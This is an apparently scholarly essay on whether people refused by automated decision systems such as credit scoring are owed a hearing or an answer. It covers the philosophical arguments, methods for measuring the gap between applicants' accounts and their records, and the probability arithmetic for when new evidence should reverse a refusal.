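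In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further than Taylor, arguing that the most popular versions of a right to an explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from them. They also object that the right's defenders demand more justification for some automated decisions than for comparable policies in social and natural science. Vredenburgh can largely avoid this objection because she applies her argument to any opaque bureaucracy, with or without algorithms.

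Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity alone does not settle the question, because how much is at stake also matters. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and 50 of the refusals turn out to be unjustified. Nobody can tell beforehand which 50, so the bank has to answer everyone. At half an hour each, that takes 5,000 hours, or 100 for each unjustified refusal it discovers. That is a lot of time for a small loan, but perhaps not for a place in care.

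The trial gives Karlan and Kugelberg a stronger reply, because the officers' reversals caused as many mistakes as they corrected. But answers might still expose decisions that are unjustified for other reasons, such as a refusal that depended on the applicant's religion.

### Terms that people could accept

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, draw on Kant, John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon to propose a "Reasonable Endorsement Test". The test permits an action only if it is allowed by principles that each affected person could reasonably endorse. For automated systems, they consider how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether some people bear an unfair share of the burden.

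Rubel and colleagues' main example is IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers in Washington, DC. The city fired teachers who scored in roughly the bottom 2 percent in 2010 and roughly the bottom 5 percent in 2011. A large part of the score came from pupils' test results, which poverty affects. In the poorest of the city's eight wards, 88 percent of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest. Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse losing their jobs on this basis.

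Part of the objection would remain even with better measurement. Rubel and colleagues imagine a reliable system that gives one teacher a low score because she set unsuitable work and another because her classroom has no air conditioning. Both scores accurately measure how much the pupils learned, but only the first teacher is responsible for hers. The second would want to tell the school why her score was low before it acted on it.

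An argument that the school must respond could combine the test with the premise that nobody could reasonably endorse a high-stakes system that need not respond to such an explanation. That premise is plausible for teachers, who may lose a career they trained for, but less so for the bank's customers. If answering letters makes every loan more expensive without improving decisions, other borrowers can reasonably object to paying for it. The nurse might have preferred cheaper loans too, before she knew the bank would refuse her.

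The school district in Houston also scored its teachers, and it refused to correct known errors. It argued that corrections would require rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and would change every other teacher's report. A teacher would be very unlikely to endorse that policy. But correcting the errors would also have made the scores more accurate, so the case is of little help in deciding whether people are owed an answer that would not improve accuracy.

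### Generalisations and individuals

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer argues that decision-makers cannot avoid generalising. The nurse might complain that the bank treated her as a statistic, but an officer who trusts her because of her eleven years of steady work also relies on a generalisation, about people with steady careers. A compulsory retirement age grounds some pilots who could still fly safely, but individual medical tests are also imperfect predictors. Decision-makers can only choose between coarser and finer generalisations, and the finer ones may not be worth their cost. Schauer does not defend every generalisation that has a statistical basis, and he accepts that using race, for example, raises further moral problems.

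Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen agreed in 2011 that treating people as individuals can't mean ignoring statistics. He took it to mean using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. If "relevant" means useful for prediction, the nurse has a claim under this view only so far as her letter helps the bank predict whether she will repay.

Benjamin Eidelson's 2013 account supports her case better. He holds that treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life, and not disparaging her capacity to make her own choices. The nurse could argue that her career is such evidence, that her letter makes it easy to obtain, and that the bank must therefore give it some weight. The young man whose landlord built a gym could not use the same argument, because the gym was luck.

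Eidelson can accept Schauer's point that the officer generalises and still insist that the nurse's own choices be among the facts the officer generalises from. The bank could reply that it is reasonable to give letters no weight, because they misled its officers as often as they helped. That is a good reason to disregard an unsupported story but a poor reason to disregard dates that the old hospital has confirmed. Even so, Eidelson's argument supports only a duty to consider the nurse's evidence, because an officer can give that evidence its due weight without telling the nurse.

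### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that every rule fails for some people, usually without anyone knowing for whom. They argue that good average accuracy does not show that a rule suits a particular person, so a decision-maker may inflict serious harm on someone only after taking due care to rule out that the person is an exception. The greater the possible harm, the more care is necessary.

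The right that Cen and Raghavan propose has three components, which they call individualization, uncertainty and harm. Individualization is how much a rule takes a person's own circumstances into account. Designers can increase it by adding features, such as total years of employment, but Cen and Raghavan give several reasons why this is not enough.

As in the contest to predict children's grades, no feature can capture chance or events that have not happened yet, and adding features leaves a model with fewer similar people to learn from. Colleges, like lenders, also never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

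Cen and Raghavan add that students can do better than the past students they resemble, so a decision-maker who relies on a prediction holds them responsible for other people's performance. They imagine a decision-maker who must choose whether to confine a newborn for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth could not justify confining the child.

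Whether a decision respects this right doesn't depend on whether the decision is correct. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right even if a sentence happened to be correct. A careful decision-maker could respect it and still make a mistake. The bank therefore can't dismiss the right by pointing to the result of its trial.

The bank might, however, respect the right without reading any letters. Suppose it gains 1 unit from a loan that a borrower repays and loses 3 from one that she doesn't. Lending pays if p > 3(1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment, which gives the nurse's threshold of 0.75. If the bank also counts a harm h to each person it refuses who would have repaid, it should lend if

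p(1 + h) > 3(1 − p), or p > 3/(4 + h).

With h = 1, the threshold falls to 0.60. The nurse, at 0.72, would get her loan even if nobody read her letter. This is only an illustration, and Cen and Raghavan do not propose a formula for harm. They point out that a judge can consider an unexpected fact, such as a defendant having dependants, whereas most models have fixed inputs. When the harm is grave, due care would presumably include listening to the person's own account.

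They also suggest a procedure for challenging decisions, modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person would have to show that the decision-maker neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed others disproportionately, and the person could then propose a procedure that avoided those problems. The nurse would get a reasoned reply about whether the rule was suitable for her, though not necessarily about each claim in her letter.

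### The same questions for everyone

Another objection is that treating applicants equally means judging them all on the same facts. This is a reason not to let letters change decisions, but the bank could still answer the letters as a courtesy.

Schauer's own work suggests a better reply. In "Giving Reasons" (1995), he argued that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives one is committed, at least provisionally, to deciding similar cases the same way. If the bank tells the nurse that it will count her years at both hospitals, it can't easily refuse to do so for the next applicant with a similar career. An officer who listens and silently reverses a refusal makes no such commitment, which leaves more room for favouritism. But applicants who never wrote to the bank would benefit only if it went back and asked them about their careers.

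A hearing can also harm the people who want one. In 1998 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff pointed out that a welfare system that tries to be fair by examining everyone's circumstances can force people into "shameful revelation", such as proving that nobody wants to employ them. If fair treatment depends on giving an account, some people must choose between their privacy and a fair decision. The nurse would face that choice if she had moved to escape a violent husband.

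A chance to speak can also count against people later. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after consulting a report that scored his risk by a secret method. When he appealed, the state's supreme court said he could have "denied or explained" the information that went into the report. Cen and Raghavan object that this put an enormous burden of proof on him.

Answers can reduce how much people have to disclose. If the bank has told earlier applicants that it needs only dates of employment, not reasons for leaving, the nurse can send the dates and leave out her marriage. Without that guidance, she may tell the bank everything in case it matters. But someone applying for care may have to describe panic attacks or incontinence because those are the relevant facts. The objection remains strong for the care applicant, because an answer can't spare her that disclosure.

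### Which duties the arguments support

Vredenburgh makes the best case for a duty to answer even when accuracy would not improve, if one accepts that advocacy requires a response. Rubel and colleagues' test can support the same duty when the stakes are high enough that people could reasonably insist on a reply. Neither argument applies to every decision. Taylor's and Karlan and Kugelberg's objections about the burden of answering are persuasive for minor decisions and for institutions that people can easily avoid.

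Fricker's and Eidelson's arguments support only a duty to listen. So does the right to be an exception where the possible harm is serious, although a lower threshold might be enough for an ordinary loan. Lippert-Rasmussen's account supports neither duty if a person's letter would not help predict the outcome. First-person authority also supports neither in a decision about credit risk, but on questions of identity it requires the decision-maker to accept what the person says.

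The strength of the nurse's claim to an answer from the bank depends largely on her alternatives. Her claim is fairly weak if other lenders use different criteria, because she can apply to them, but strong if they all buy the same score, because they will all repeat the same mistake.

The answer could be short. The bank might write that it accepts the applicant's dates of employment but no longer lets such dates outweigh the score, because officers who overrode the score on that basis last year made as many new mistakes as they corrected. She could then ask how many of the new mistakes involved applicants whose dates a former employer had confirmed.

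## Can the gap between the account and the record be measured?

The nurse could learn from the bank's answer how it had treated her letter, but not how often its form fails applicants. Someone would have to compare many accounts with the matching records and measure how much they differ. Elstner and Potthast have proposed two ways to do this. One, published in March 2026, counts the pieces of information that an account adds to the record. The other, from November, involves asking people which facts are relevant in their own case and checking how many the record contains. So far they have tested both methods only on software-generated accounts.

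### Sorting the mismatches

The counting method compares a record with the same person's account, which never reaches the decision system. Elstner and Potthast sort the mismatches into additions, omissions and contradictions, with examples like these:

| Mismatch | Account | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: new subject | parrot | nothing about pets |
| Addition: further fact | vegan, no soy | diet: no soy |
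| Addition: more detail | nurse | skilled employee |
| Omission: missing subject | nothing about pets | pet: parrot |
| Omission: missing fact | vegan | diet: vegan, no soy |
| Omission: less detail | skilled employee | nurse |
| Contradiction: different fact | vegan | diet: none |
| Contradiction: different figure | 5 years | more than 8 years |

The nurse's letter would contain mostly additions. Her eleven years of unbroken work are a further fact about her employment, and "two months" is more detailed than "less than one year". But if she writes "I have been in work for eleven years", a reader who doesn't know that the form covers only her present employer might take this for a contradiction. Telling additions from contradictions takes knowledge of lending and sometimes a check of the facts, so Elstner and Potthast leave contradictions to experts, who could reclassify them. Their score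 therefore leaves out contradictions, although these include some of the errors a bank could most easily fix, such as the wrong debt-to-income ratio in Aisha's mortgage application.

They also leave omissions out of the score, because the system still has any information the applicant doesn't mention. That makes sense for a single decision, but across thousands of letters, a designer might learn from omissions which questions applicants consider pointless. For example, the German Credit records include whether the applicant has a registered telephone, which few people would mention when arguing for a loan. But applicants would also leave out an overdraft, so a designer could easily misread their silence.

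### Counting what a letter adds

Annotators divide the letter into pieces of information and label every piece, whether or not it seems important. A piece may match a feature in the record, give more detail than the record does, or have no counterpart there. The smallest pieces without a counterpart are "aspects". Annotators group related aspects under a new subject, such as income, if it comes up in several letters. The score is a simple sum:

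score = further mentions of recorded features + new subjects + aspects + more detailed entries.

Elstner and Potthast work through the record of a 21-year-old who wanted to borrow 1,049 Deutschmarks for furniture or equipment. According to the record, the applicant was a skilled employee with less than a year in the job and less than 100 marks in savings. OpenAI's model o3 turned this into a letter from a junior administrative officer with a net salary of 2,290 marks and savings of 45 marks, who wanted a computer and a filing cabinet for a part-time bookkeeping business. The letter scores 25, the sum of 2 further mentions, 20 new subjects and aspects, and 3 more detailed entries.

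The record also lists the applicant as having no other instalment plans, while the letter mentions a mail-order credit of 38 marks a month. This looks like a contradiction, but the annotators had no label for one.

Elstner and Potthast call the total "representation fidelity", a confusing name because the total rises as the record leaves more out. An applicant who wrote nothing would score 0, the same as one whose record was perfect. Elstner and Potthast concede that no specific score counts as good, since people can always add more, and that a score is meaningful only when compared with those of other people or systems.

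Even comparisons can mislead. The nurse might send three sentences that add five pieces of information, one of which would get her the loan. Another applicant might describe his new kitchen at length and add 25. Going by the count, the bank's form would seem to serve him worse than her. Similarly, a bank that allowed 2,000 words would seem to have poorer records than one that allowed 200. Elstner and Potthast suggest that experts could give more weight to relevant pieces, but they have not worked out how.

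### Letters that nobody sent

Elstner and Potthast tried the method on loan letters from their set of 30,000. Six language models had each written five letters for every record in the German Credit Dataset. Two expert annotators labelled 47 of the letters, chosen to cover all the models and a range of content. The average score was 23.65, including 15.32 aspects and 4.78 new subjects. The letters left out about seven of the record's 20 features.

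The annotators' agreement depends on how strictly one compares them. If a and b are the numbers of labels that each annotator used, and m is the number on which they agreed, a standard measure of agreement is

F1 = 2m / (a + b),

which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.340 when a match required the same label on exactly the same stretch of text, and 0.765 when the stretches only had to overlap. If each annotator had used 30 labels on a letter, they would have agreed on about 10 by the strict standard and 23 by the relaxed one. They evidently noticed much the same information but divided it up differently. This is a weakness in a method based on counting, because one annotator may treat a savings balance and an insurance policy as a single piece and another as two. Elstner and Potthast recommend averaging the scores of several annotators.

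A more basic problem is that the models had instructions to invent plausible details wherever an entry was abstract. The average of 23.65 therefore measures how much six models make up when asked, and different instructions would have produced a different number. The bookkeeper's letter dates the start of the job to December 2024 but gives the salary in marks, which Germany replaced with the euro in 2002. It also places the job in Charlottenburg, a district of Berlin, although *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces the records to a regional bank in southern Germany.

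The records also contain errors. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version of the data on loans from 1973 to 1975. It warns of "severe errors in the coding information" in the popular release, which Elstner and Potthast used. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, that release reverses the entry for foreign workers, so fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers appear to be German. The release also appears to state each borrower's sex, but nobody can recover this from the data because single men share a code with women who are or have been married.

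The record in the worked example describes a foreign worker and a woman who is or was married. But the coding was reversed, so the applicant was not a foreign worker and may have been a single man. In the letter, the applicant's bank account is overdrawn after paying for a language course, and o3 may have guessed that a foreign worker would spend money this way. A real borrower could have told the bank that the entry was wrong, but a model that receives a false entry as fact will usually build on it. The collection is therefore a poor test of whether people's accounts can expose errors in a record, even though exposing errors is one of the main reasons to collect accounts.

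Elstner and Potthast recommend invented letters for early checks and prototypes, not as a substitute for real ones. The collection is adequate for testing whether two people can apply the labels at all.

### Why real letters would differ

Evidence from college admissions suggests that language models don't mention roughly what applicants mention, which would make them less useful as stand-ins. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared 1,600 real admissions essays with 1,000 that GPT-5-mini wrote for the same prompts. They gave essays higher scores the farther they lay from the common clusters of ideas and the less they fitted any one cluster. On average, the real essays scored about one standard deviation higher.

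Applicants whose essays differed more from the model's tended to have slightly higher SAT scores and, by an even smaller margin, higher college grades. These associations are too weak to show much about any one applicant, but they suggest that the unusual content the model left out was not just bad writing or noise.

Using six models instead of one may not have added much variety to Elstner and Potthast's letters. Moon and colleagues found that people's ideas for using a brick ranged more widely than ideas from 66 models. They also cite research suggesting that newer models resemble one another more than older ones did. Thinking of uses for a brick is very different from writing about a loan, and Elstner and Potthast gave their models a different record for each set of letters, which should have added some variety. But *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*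 mentions an earlier study of AI-written essays whose findings did not change when applicants' demographic details were added to the instructions. When Elstner and Potthast plotted their own letters by similarity, the letters clustered by model.

The details that models invent may also be too positive. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that descriptions of imaginary people became more positive as models supplied more of the detail, and often used words such as "proud" and "family". The mail-order credit invented for the bookkeeper, for example, is "never late". Real applicants with something to explain might write about a divorce or a gambling debt, and a bank needs to know whether its form can handle those.

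*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) reviews research that used loan descriptions written by real borrowers to predict default. An auditor could compare the same descriptions with the borrowers' records and count what the records lacked. Descriptions from before ChatGPT would be especially useful, because newer ones might also contain invented padding.

### Software that compares the two descriptions

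Elstner and Potthast could not label 30,000 letters by hand, so they also tried an automatic measure called word mover's distance. It uses GloVe, a 2014 method that represents each word as a list of numbers, placing words that occur in similar contexts close together. The measure is the smallest total distance that the words of one text would have to move to match the words of the other. A greater distance between the record and the letter should mean that the letter adds more.

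For the 47 labelled letters, the distances from the best version had a correlation of 0.48 with the manual score, which means they explained about 23 percent of the variation in the scores. With so few letters, the correlation could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.7, by a rough calculation. The best version's highest correlation with any component of the score was 0.49, for more detailed entries. Elstner and Potthast expected that deleting words that appear in both texts would bring out the differences, but the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.30 for the version they tried this on.

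Even with a better correlation, an auditor would learn only that the two texts are far apart, not that the missing fact is eleven years of work. The method could also miss an important difference in meaning, because "I have missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment" contain nearly the same words.

Newer methods have a language model list the facts in a text and check each one separately. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) tested this on computer-written answers to search questions. Language models judged whether each answer supported a fact, and mostly agreed with human assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though the models were somewhat stricter. If a model were equally strict when checking whether a record covers the claims in a letter, it would exaggerate the gap between the two. The study also used only one set of human judgements, so it could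 not show whether models disagree with people more than people disagree with one another.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as the same fact. In *Is He Extroverted?* (2026), a paper on simulating people with language models, annotators named up to five facts missing from a basic description of a person that were likely to influence that person's answer to a question. Software then matched two annotators' suggestions if one implied or contradicted the other, so "whether he is introverted" matched "whether he is extroverted". This works well for a designer choosing which question to add to a form, but it would be a bad way to check an individual's entries, because a letter that contradicted the record would count as agreeing with it.

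The variety of what people write makes the task harder. *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference of the International Society for Quality of Life Research* includes a study in which cancer researchers used GPT-4o to sort free-text concerns from patients recovering from surgery. To check the model, a trained coder went through the responses of 147 thyroid patients and found 111 different symptoms. These patients had all had the same kind of operation. Loan applicants may have little in common, so what they write could vary even more.

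### What patients' own words added

A study of psychotherapy patients comes closer to what an audit of real accounts might look like. Sales, Neves and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing and missing the patient's story through outcome measures*, studied 107 outpatients in Portugal who were about to start treatment for psychiatric problems or addiction. Each patient wrote down the two problems that troubled them most and one thing that was hard to do because of them. They then filled in two standard questionnaires, the CORE-OM, which has 34 items on general distress, and the PHQ-9, which has nine on depression.

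The researchers sorted the 279 written answers into 51 themes and checked whether each theme appeared in the questionnaires. A third of the themes were clearly missing from the distress questionnaire and 84 percent from the depression questionnaire. Among patients who scored high enough to count as clinical cases, 71 percent had named at least one problem that the distress questionnaire did not cover, and 95 percent had named one missing from the depression questionnaire. Problems at work and worries about relatives were the most common themes.

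The coders knew that missing problems were the expected result, which might have biased them. To guard against this, Sales and colleagues counted a theme as missing only if it clearly had no match. The coders' agreement on themes was also high, between 0.81 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their task was easier than that of the loan letter annotators, because they gave each answer a single code, mostly from a ready-made list.

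The limit of three answers also means that a patient can't raise the count by writing more. A bank could similarly ask applicants for the three facts about themselves that matter most for the loan. But a count of unmatched answers doesn't show that the questionnaires gave the wrong result. Sales and colleagues point out that the missing problems may rise and fall with those the questionnaires do cover. Someone who fears losing her job may sleep badly, for example, and the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep. A bank's record could also reflect a fact indirectly, as when long, steady employment shows up in an applicant's savings.

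### Choosing questions from people's own lists

Elstner and Potthast's second method changes how designers choose what goes into the record. They call it uniqueness-aware feature engineering, and it has six steps:

1. Ask everyone in a training group, or someone who knows them well, to list the facts that are relevant in their case.
2. Measure how much the lists differ.
3. Keep only the facts that enough people list.
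4. Try different cut-offs for "enough", and choose the one that gives the most accurate predictions while keeping average coverage above an agreed minimum.
5. Publish a report on which facts the record includes, which it leaves out and which groups it covers worst.
6. Once the system is in use, tell each person how well the record covers their own list.

The third step uses prevalence, the share of people who list a fact. If k(f) of N people list fact f, its prevalence is

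p(f) = k(f) / N,

and the record includes f if p(f) is at least as high as the cut-off.

The lists contain the names of facts but not their values. The nurse would write "total years of employment", not "eleven years". The method can therefore show that a form lacks a question, but not that an answer on it is wrong. Elstner and Potthast say it is still unclear whether designers should collect names, values or both.

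For the second step, they calculate, among other things, the chance that a random draw of facts would exactly reproduce someone's list. In their test, this chance was typically around 1 in 10³⁵. Almost any group of people with long lists would give tiny probabilities, so this is weaker evidence that everyone is unique than it sounds. A more informative figure is the average overlap between two people's lists, which was only 13 percent of their combined facts.

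### A test on 400 imaginary people

The test used 400 computer-generated people in four groups of 237, 98, 43 and 22. They could choose from 570 facts. Of these, 150 were common to most people, 120 were specific to one of the groups, and 300 were mostly rare. A typical person listed 29.

With a cut-off of 2 percent, the record contained 236 facts. It covered an average of 93.5 percent of the facts on a person's list in the largest group and 70.8 percent in the smallest. The cut-off explains much of this difference. Two percent of 400 is eight people, which is about 3 percent of the largest group but 36 percent of the smallest. So a fact that mattered only to the smallest group had to appear on more than a third of its members' lists to get into the record.

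Rare facts did worst. The finished system kept only one of the 300, according to a breakdown that for some reason gives the total as 241 facts. The system would almost certainly leave out a landlord who builds a gym for his tenant, even though this method begins by asking the tenant what matters.

The test did not clearly show the gain in accuracy expected from leaving out rare facts. Accuracy was 0.717, plus or minus 0.046, with 236 facts and 0.688 with nearly all of them. The difference, about 12 people in 400, is smaller than the margin of error, so it may be due to chance. With only ten facts, accuracy fell to 0.518, little better than tossing a coin.

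Groups with better coverage also did not always get more accurate decisions. The group of 98 had the highest coverage, at 93.9 percent, but the lowest accuracy, at 63.3 percent. The group of 43 had lower coverage, at 88 percent, but the system was right about 81.4 percent of its members. These groups are small, and the people's outcomes were as artificial as their lists, so the figures are weak evidence about real lending. They do show that an institution cannot assume its decisions about a group are sound because the record covers that group well.

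Elstner and Potthast then added 100 new people. Of these, 79 listed at least one fact that nobody in the training group had listed, mostly because the simulation gave each newcomer an average of 1.5 such facts. Average coverage was 93.8 percent for newcomers with no new facts and 83.8 percent for those with three or more. Arithmetic alone would produce a drop of about this size, because the record cannot contain a fact that nobody has listed before, and missing three facts out of 29 lowers coverage by about ten points. The institution should still consider adding a question about any new fact that keeps appearing on people's lists, as Elstner and Potthast suggest.

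### Two meanings of coverage

The definition of coverage in the paper does not match its results. Elstner and Potthast define coverage as a Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts that two lists share by the number that appear on either list. If x is the set of facts in the record and d is the set on the person's list, this is

J = |x ∩ d| / |x ∪ d|.

But their figures give the share of the person's facts that the record retains:

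R = |x ∩ d| / |d|.

One of the newcomers, from the smallest group, listed 29 facts, 20 of which were among the 236 in the record. The paper gives this person's coverage as 0.69, which is 20/29. But the paper defines coverage as the Jaccard index, which would be 20 / (236 + 29 − 20), or 20/245, about 0.08. Even if the record had contained all 29 facts, the index would have been only 29/236, or about 0.12, below the paper's minimum coverage of 0.60.

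The choice of formula affects which record looks best. The table below gives the retained shares and accuracies from the test, along with approximate Jaccard indexes calculated by assuming that everyone lists 29 facts.

| Facts in the record | Share retained | Approximate Jaccard index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 | 0.989 | 0.05 | 0.688 |
| 236 | 0.918 | 0.11 | 0.717 |
| 95 | 0.700 | 0.20 | 0.670 |
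| 10 | 0.202 | 0.18 | 0.518 |

The longest record scores best on the share retained but worst on the Jaccard index, which falls with every fact in the record that the person did not list. The index works for comparing two people's lists, but a form has to serve many people, and most of its questions will be irrelevant to some of them. The retained share is closer to what people ordinarily mean by coverage.

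A drawback of this measure is that adding questions can never lower it, so a bank could reach 100 percent by asking about everything, including matters applicants would rather keep private. The only check on this in the six steps is accuracy, which would not stop a bank from asking intrusive questions that predict well.

The way an institution averages its results also matters. The paper gives the overall coverage of the chosen record as 0.918 in one place and 0.866 in another, and both figures can be calculated from the group results. The higher figure counts every person equally, while the lower one counts every group equally, so the 22 people in the smallest group have as much weight as the 237 in the largest. If a bank published only the higher figure, it would be accurate, but readers could easily miss how badly the record served the smallest group.

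### A fit report for the nurse

In the test, people counted as well represented if the record covered at least 90 percent of their list, and as poorly represented if it covered less than 75 percent. Only two of the 100 newcomers were poorly represented, both from the smallest group, which had three newcomers. Elstner and Potthast suggest flagging such people for human review, and leave it to experts and society to set the limits.

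Suppose the nurse lists her income, her savings, her time in her current job, her total years of employment and her reason for moving. The bank's form has a place for only the first three, so her coverage is 60 percent and she counts as poorly represented. Another applicant lists ten facts, and the form has a place for nine. He counts as well represented, although the form leaves out that his employer is about to close. Coverage weights every fact equally, so it cannot show that his record is more misleading than hers.

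The result also depends on whether the bank asks for the nurse's account before or after she sees the form. If she sees the form first, she may assume the bank cares only about what is on it and list the same facts, which would give a coverage of 100 percent. Sales and colleagues had patients describe their problems before they saw either questionnaire. A bank that wanted a flattering report could show applicants the form first. Applicants who don't know what matters to a lender would also tend to write short, conventional lists and appear well represented.

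If the bank asks the nurse first, the fit report would at least name the two facts that the form left out, so she could raise them. But the bank could not tell from the report whether her eleven years of work would have raised her estimated probability of repayment from 72 percent to above 75 percent.

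## When should an account overturn a decision?

Even if the bank confirms the nurse's eleven years of work, it still has to decide whether they justify reversing its refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues judge the refusal by the bank's own aims, and set aside complaints about the aims themselves, such as that the threshold is too strict. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts a certain risk of being wrong, has reason to reverse a refusal that doesn't fit those aims.

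### Three grounds for reversal

A refusal can be wrong because the model's estimate is poor, because a value in the bank's files is false, or because the record leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues derive a ground for reversal from each.

A bank could usually have trained many other models that are about as accurate overall but differ in arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose three out of ten such models would approve a particular applicant and seven would refuse her. If her true probability of repaying is above the threshold for approval, the seven refusals are wrong, and if it is below, the three approvals are. A model drawn at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

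Disagreement among the models seems a better reason to have a person review a refusal than to reverse it, though Freiesleben and colleagues think it can justify a reversal. The disagreement guarantees only a minimum chance of error, equal to the share of models in the minority. That share can't exceed half, so it never shows that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. An applicant's account can't supply evidence of this disagreement, because only the bank can train the models.

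An account is more useful when the bank's data is wrong. The bank may have recorded a court judgment against someone with the same name, or failed to record a new job. If the applicant proves the correct information and the bank's model then approves her, the bank can defend its refusal only by casting doubt on the model. If she is still below the threshold after the correction, the bank should fix its files but has no reason to lend.

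Nothing in the nurse's record is false, so she needs overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the record that would reverse the decision if the bank considered them. A student suspected of cheating can show a professor early drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history, and a reasonable professor will consider them, but software that reads only the finished essay has no access to them. Even overruling evidence will not expose every mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who looks like a bad risk on all the available evidence but later wins the lottery and repays.

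### What an explanation can show

Many researchers have hoped that explanations of a model would let people contest its decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant the model would treat differently. LIME estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the model's prediction for applicants like this one. Anchors looks for a few entries that are almost enough by themselves to produce the decision.

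In an example from the German Credit data, a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. A difference of 38 marks should not matter, and if anything the larger loan is riskier, so the model is presumably wrong about one of the requests, but that could be the one it would have approved. The explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant, and most models make errors somewhere. LIME provides even weaker evidence, because a prediction can be slightly off without changing any decision.

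The model in this example was overfitted and got 68 percent of its test cases right, while approving everybody would have got about 70 percent right. A better model might behave less strangely, but any odd behavior could still be interpreted in the same two ways.

Explanations can achieve more when the complaint is discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine that an employer rejects Kenji but would have hired him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that because the decision depended on his race, he is entitled to demand that the employer revoke it, whatever else would have changed the result. This objection is ethical, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately consider only errors of prediction. Kenji would also need to learn how the model treats race, which he can't discover by describing himself.

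### How much a new fact can change

For a refused applicant with record x and a bank with threshold τ, a fact e is overruling evidence if

P(Y = 1 | X = x) ≤ τ but P(Y = 1 | X = x, E = e) > τ.

The first probability uses the record alone, and the second adds the new fact. For example, a bank might earn £500 on each loan that a borrower repays and lose £750 on each default, so lending is profitable only when the probability of repayment is above 0.60. From his record alone, a self-employed decorator has a 0.55 probability of repaying, so the bank refuses him. He replies that he has paid his rent on time for five years.

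The value of this fact depends on how much more common it is among people who repay than among people who default. The calculation is easiest with odds, which divide the probability of repayment by the probability of default:

new odds = old odds × P(e | repays, x) / P(e | defaults, x).

*The principle of total evidence reprised* (Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for evidence in criminal trials and calls the ratio the value of the evidence. The decorator's old odds of repaying are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Suppose that, among applicants with his record, 60 percent of those who repay and 30 percent of those who default have paid their rent on time for five years. If his landlord confirms his claim, his odds double to 2.44, a probability of 0.71, and the bank should lend to him.

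If nobody checks, the bank learns only that he made the claim. Perhaps 90 percent of people who repay would make it, and 70 percent of people who default. The ratio is then 0.90/0.70, or 1.29, and his probability of repaying rises to 0.61, barely above the threshold. If 75 percent of defaulters made the claim, he would be back below it. If everyone made the claim, the ratio would be 1 and his probability would stay at 0.55.

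The closer someone is to the threshold, the less evidence they need. The nurse, whose probability of repaying is 0.72 against a threshold of 0.75, needs a fact only 1.17 times as common among people who repay as among people who don't. An applicant to the decorator's bank with a probability of 0.30 would need a fact 3.5 times as common, and few facts about a person's life are likely to meet that standard.

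The comparison must be between people with the same record. If the bank knows the decorator's bank balance and credit history, these may already reflect most of what his rent payments would show, in which case the ratio will be close to 1. He also can't double his odds again by proving that he pays his electricity bill on time, unless that adds something to what the rent shows. An officer who reads several reassuring facts in one letter could easily count the same good habit more than once.

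### Does more evidence make decisions better?

Freiesleben and colleagues justify letting further evidence overrule a decision by citing the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their probabilities on all the evidence they have. They also offer a theorem that if a bank knows the true probabilities with and without some extra facts, using those facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Wrong decisions include loans that end in default and refusals of people who would have repaid.

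The theorem does not hold for every threshold. Its proof, in the paper's appendix, assumes that lending whenever the probability exceeds τ produces the fewest errors. In general, this is true only if τ is 0.5, a condition that the theorem doesn't state.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is at least 0.80, and 100 applicants each have a probability of 0.82 according to the record. The bank lends to all of them, and 18 default. Then suppose a new fact divides them into 60 people at 0.90 and 40 people at 0.70. The bank refuses the 40, although 28 of them would have repaid.

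| | Record alone | Record and new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that end in default | 18 | 6 |
| Refusals of people who would have repaid | 0 | 28 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Average cost per applicant | 0.144 | 0.104 |

The share of wrong decisions almost doubles, but the bank is better off. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense for a bank that considers a default four times as bad as refusing a good borrower. The last row weights the two errors in that ratio, at 0.8 and 0.2.

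A corrected theorem would be about costs. If the threshold matches the bank's costs and the probabilities are right, free evidence never raises the expected cost of its decisions. When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the original theorem follows. The corrected theorem is a special case of a result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Schurz (2024) reconstructs the proof in *The Principle of Total Evidence* and stresses that it holds for any goals, provided that getting the evidence costs next to nothing.

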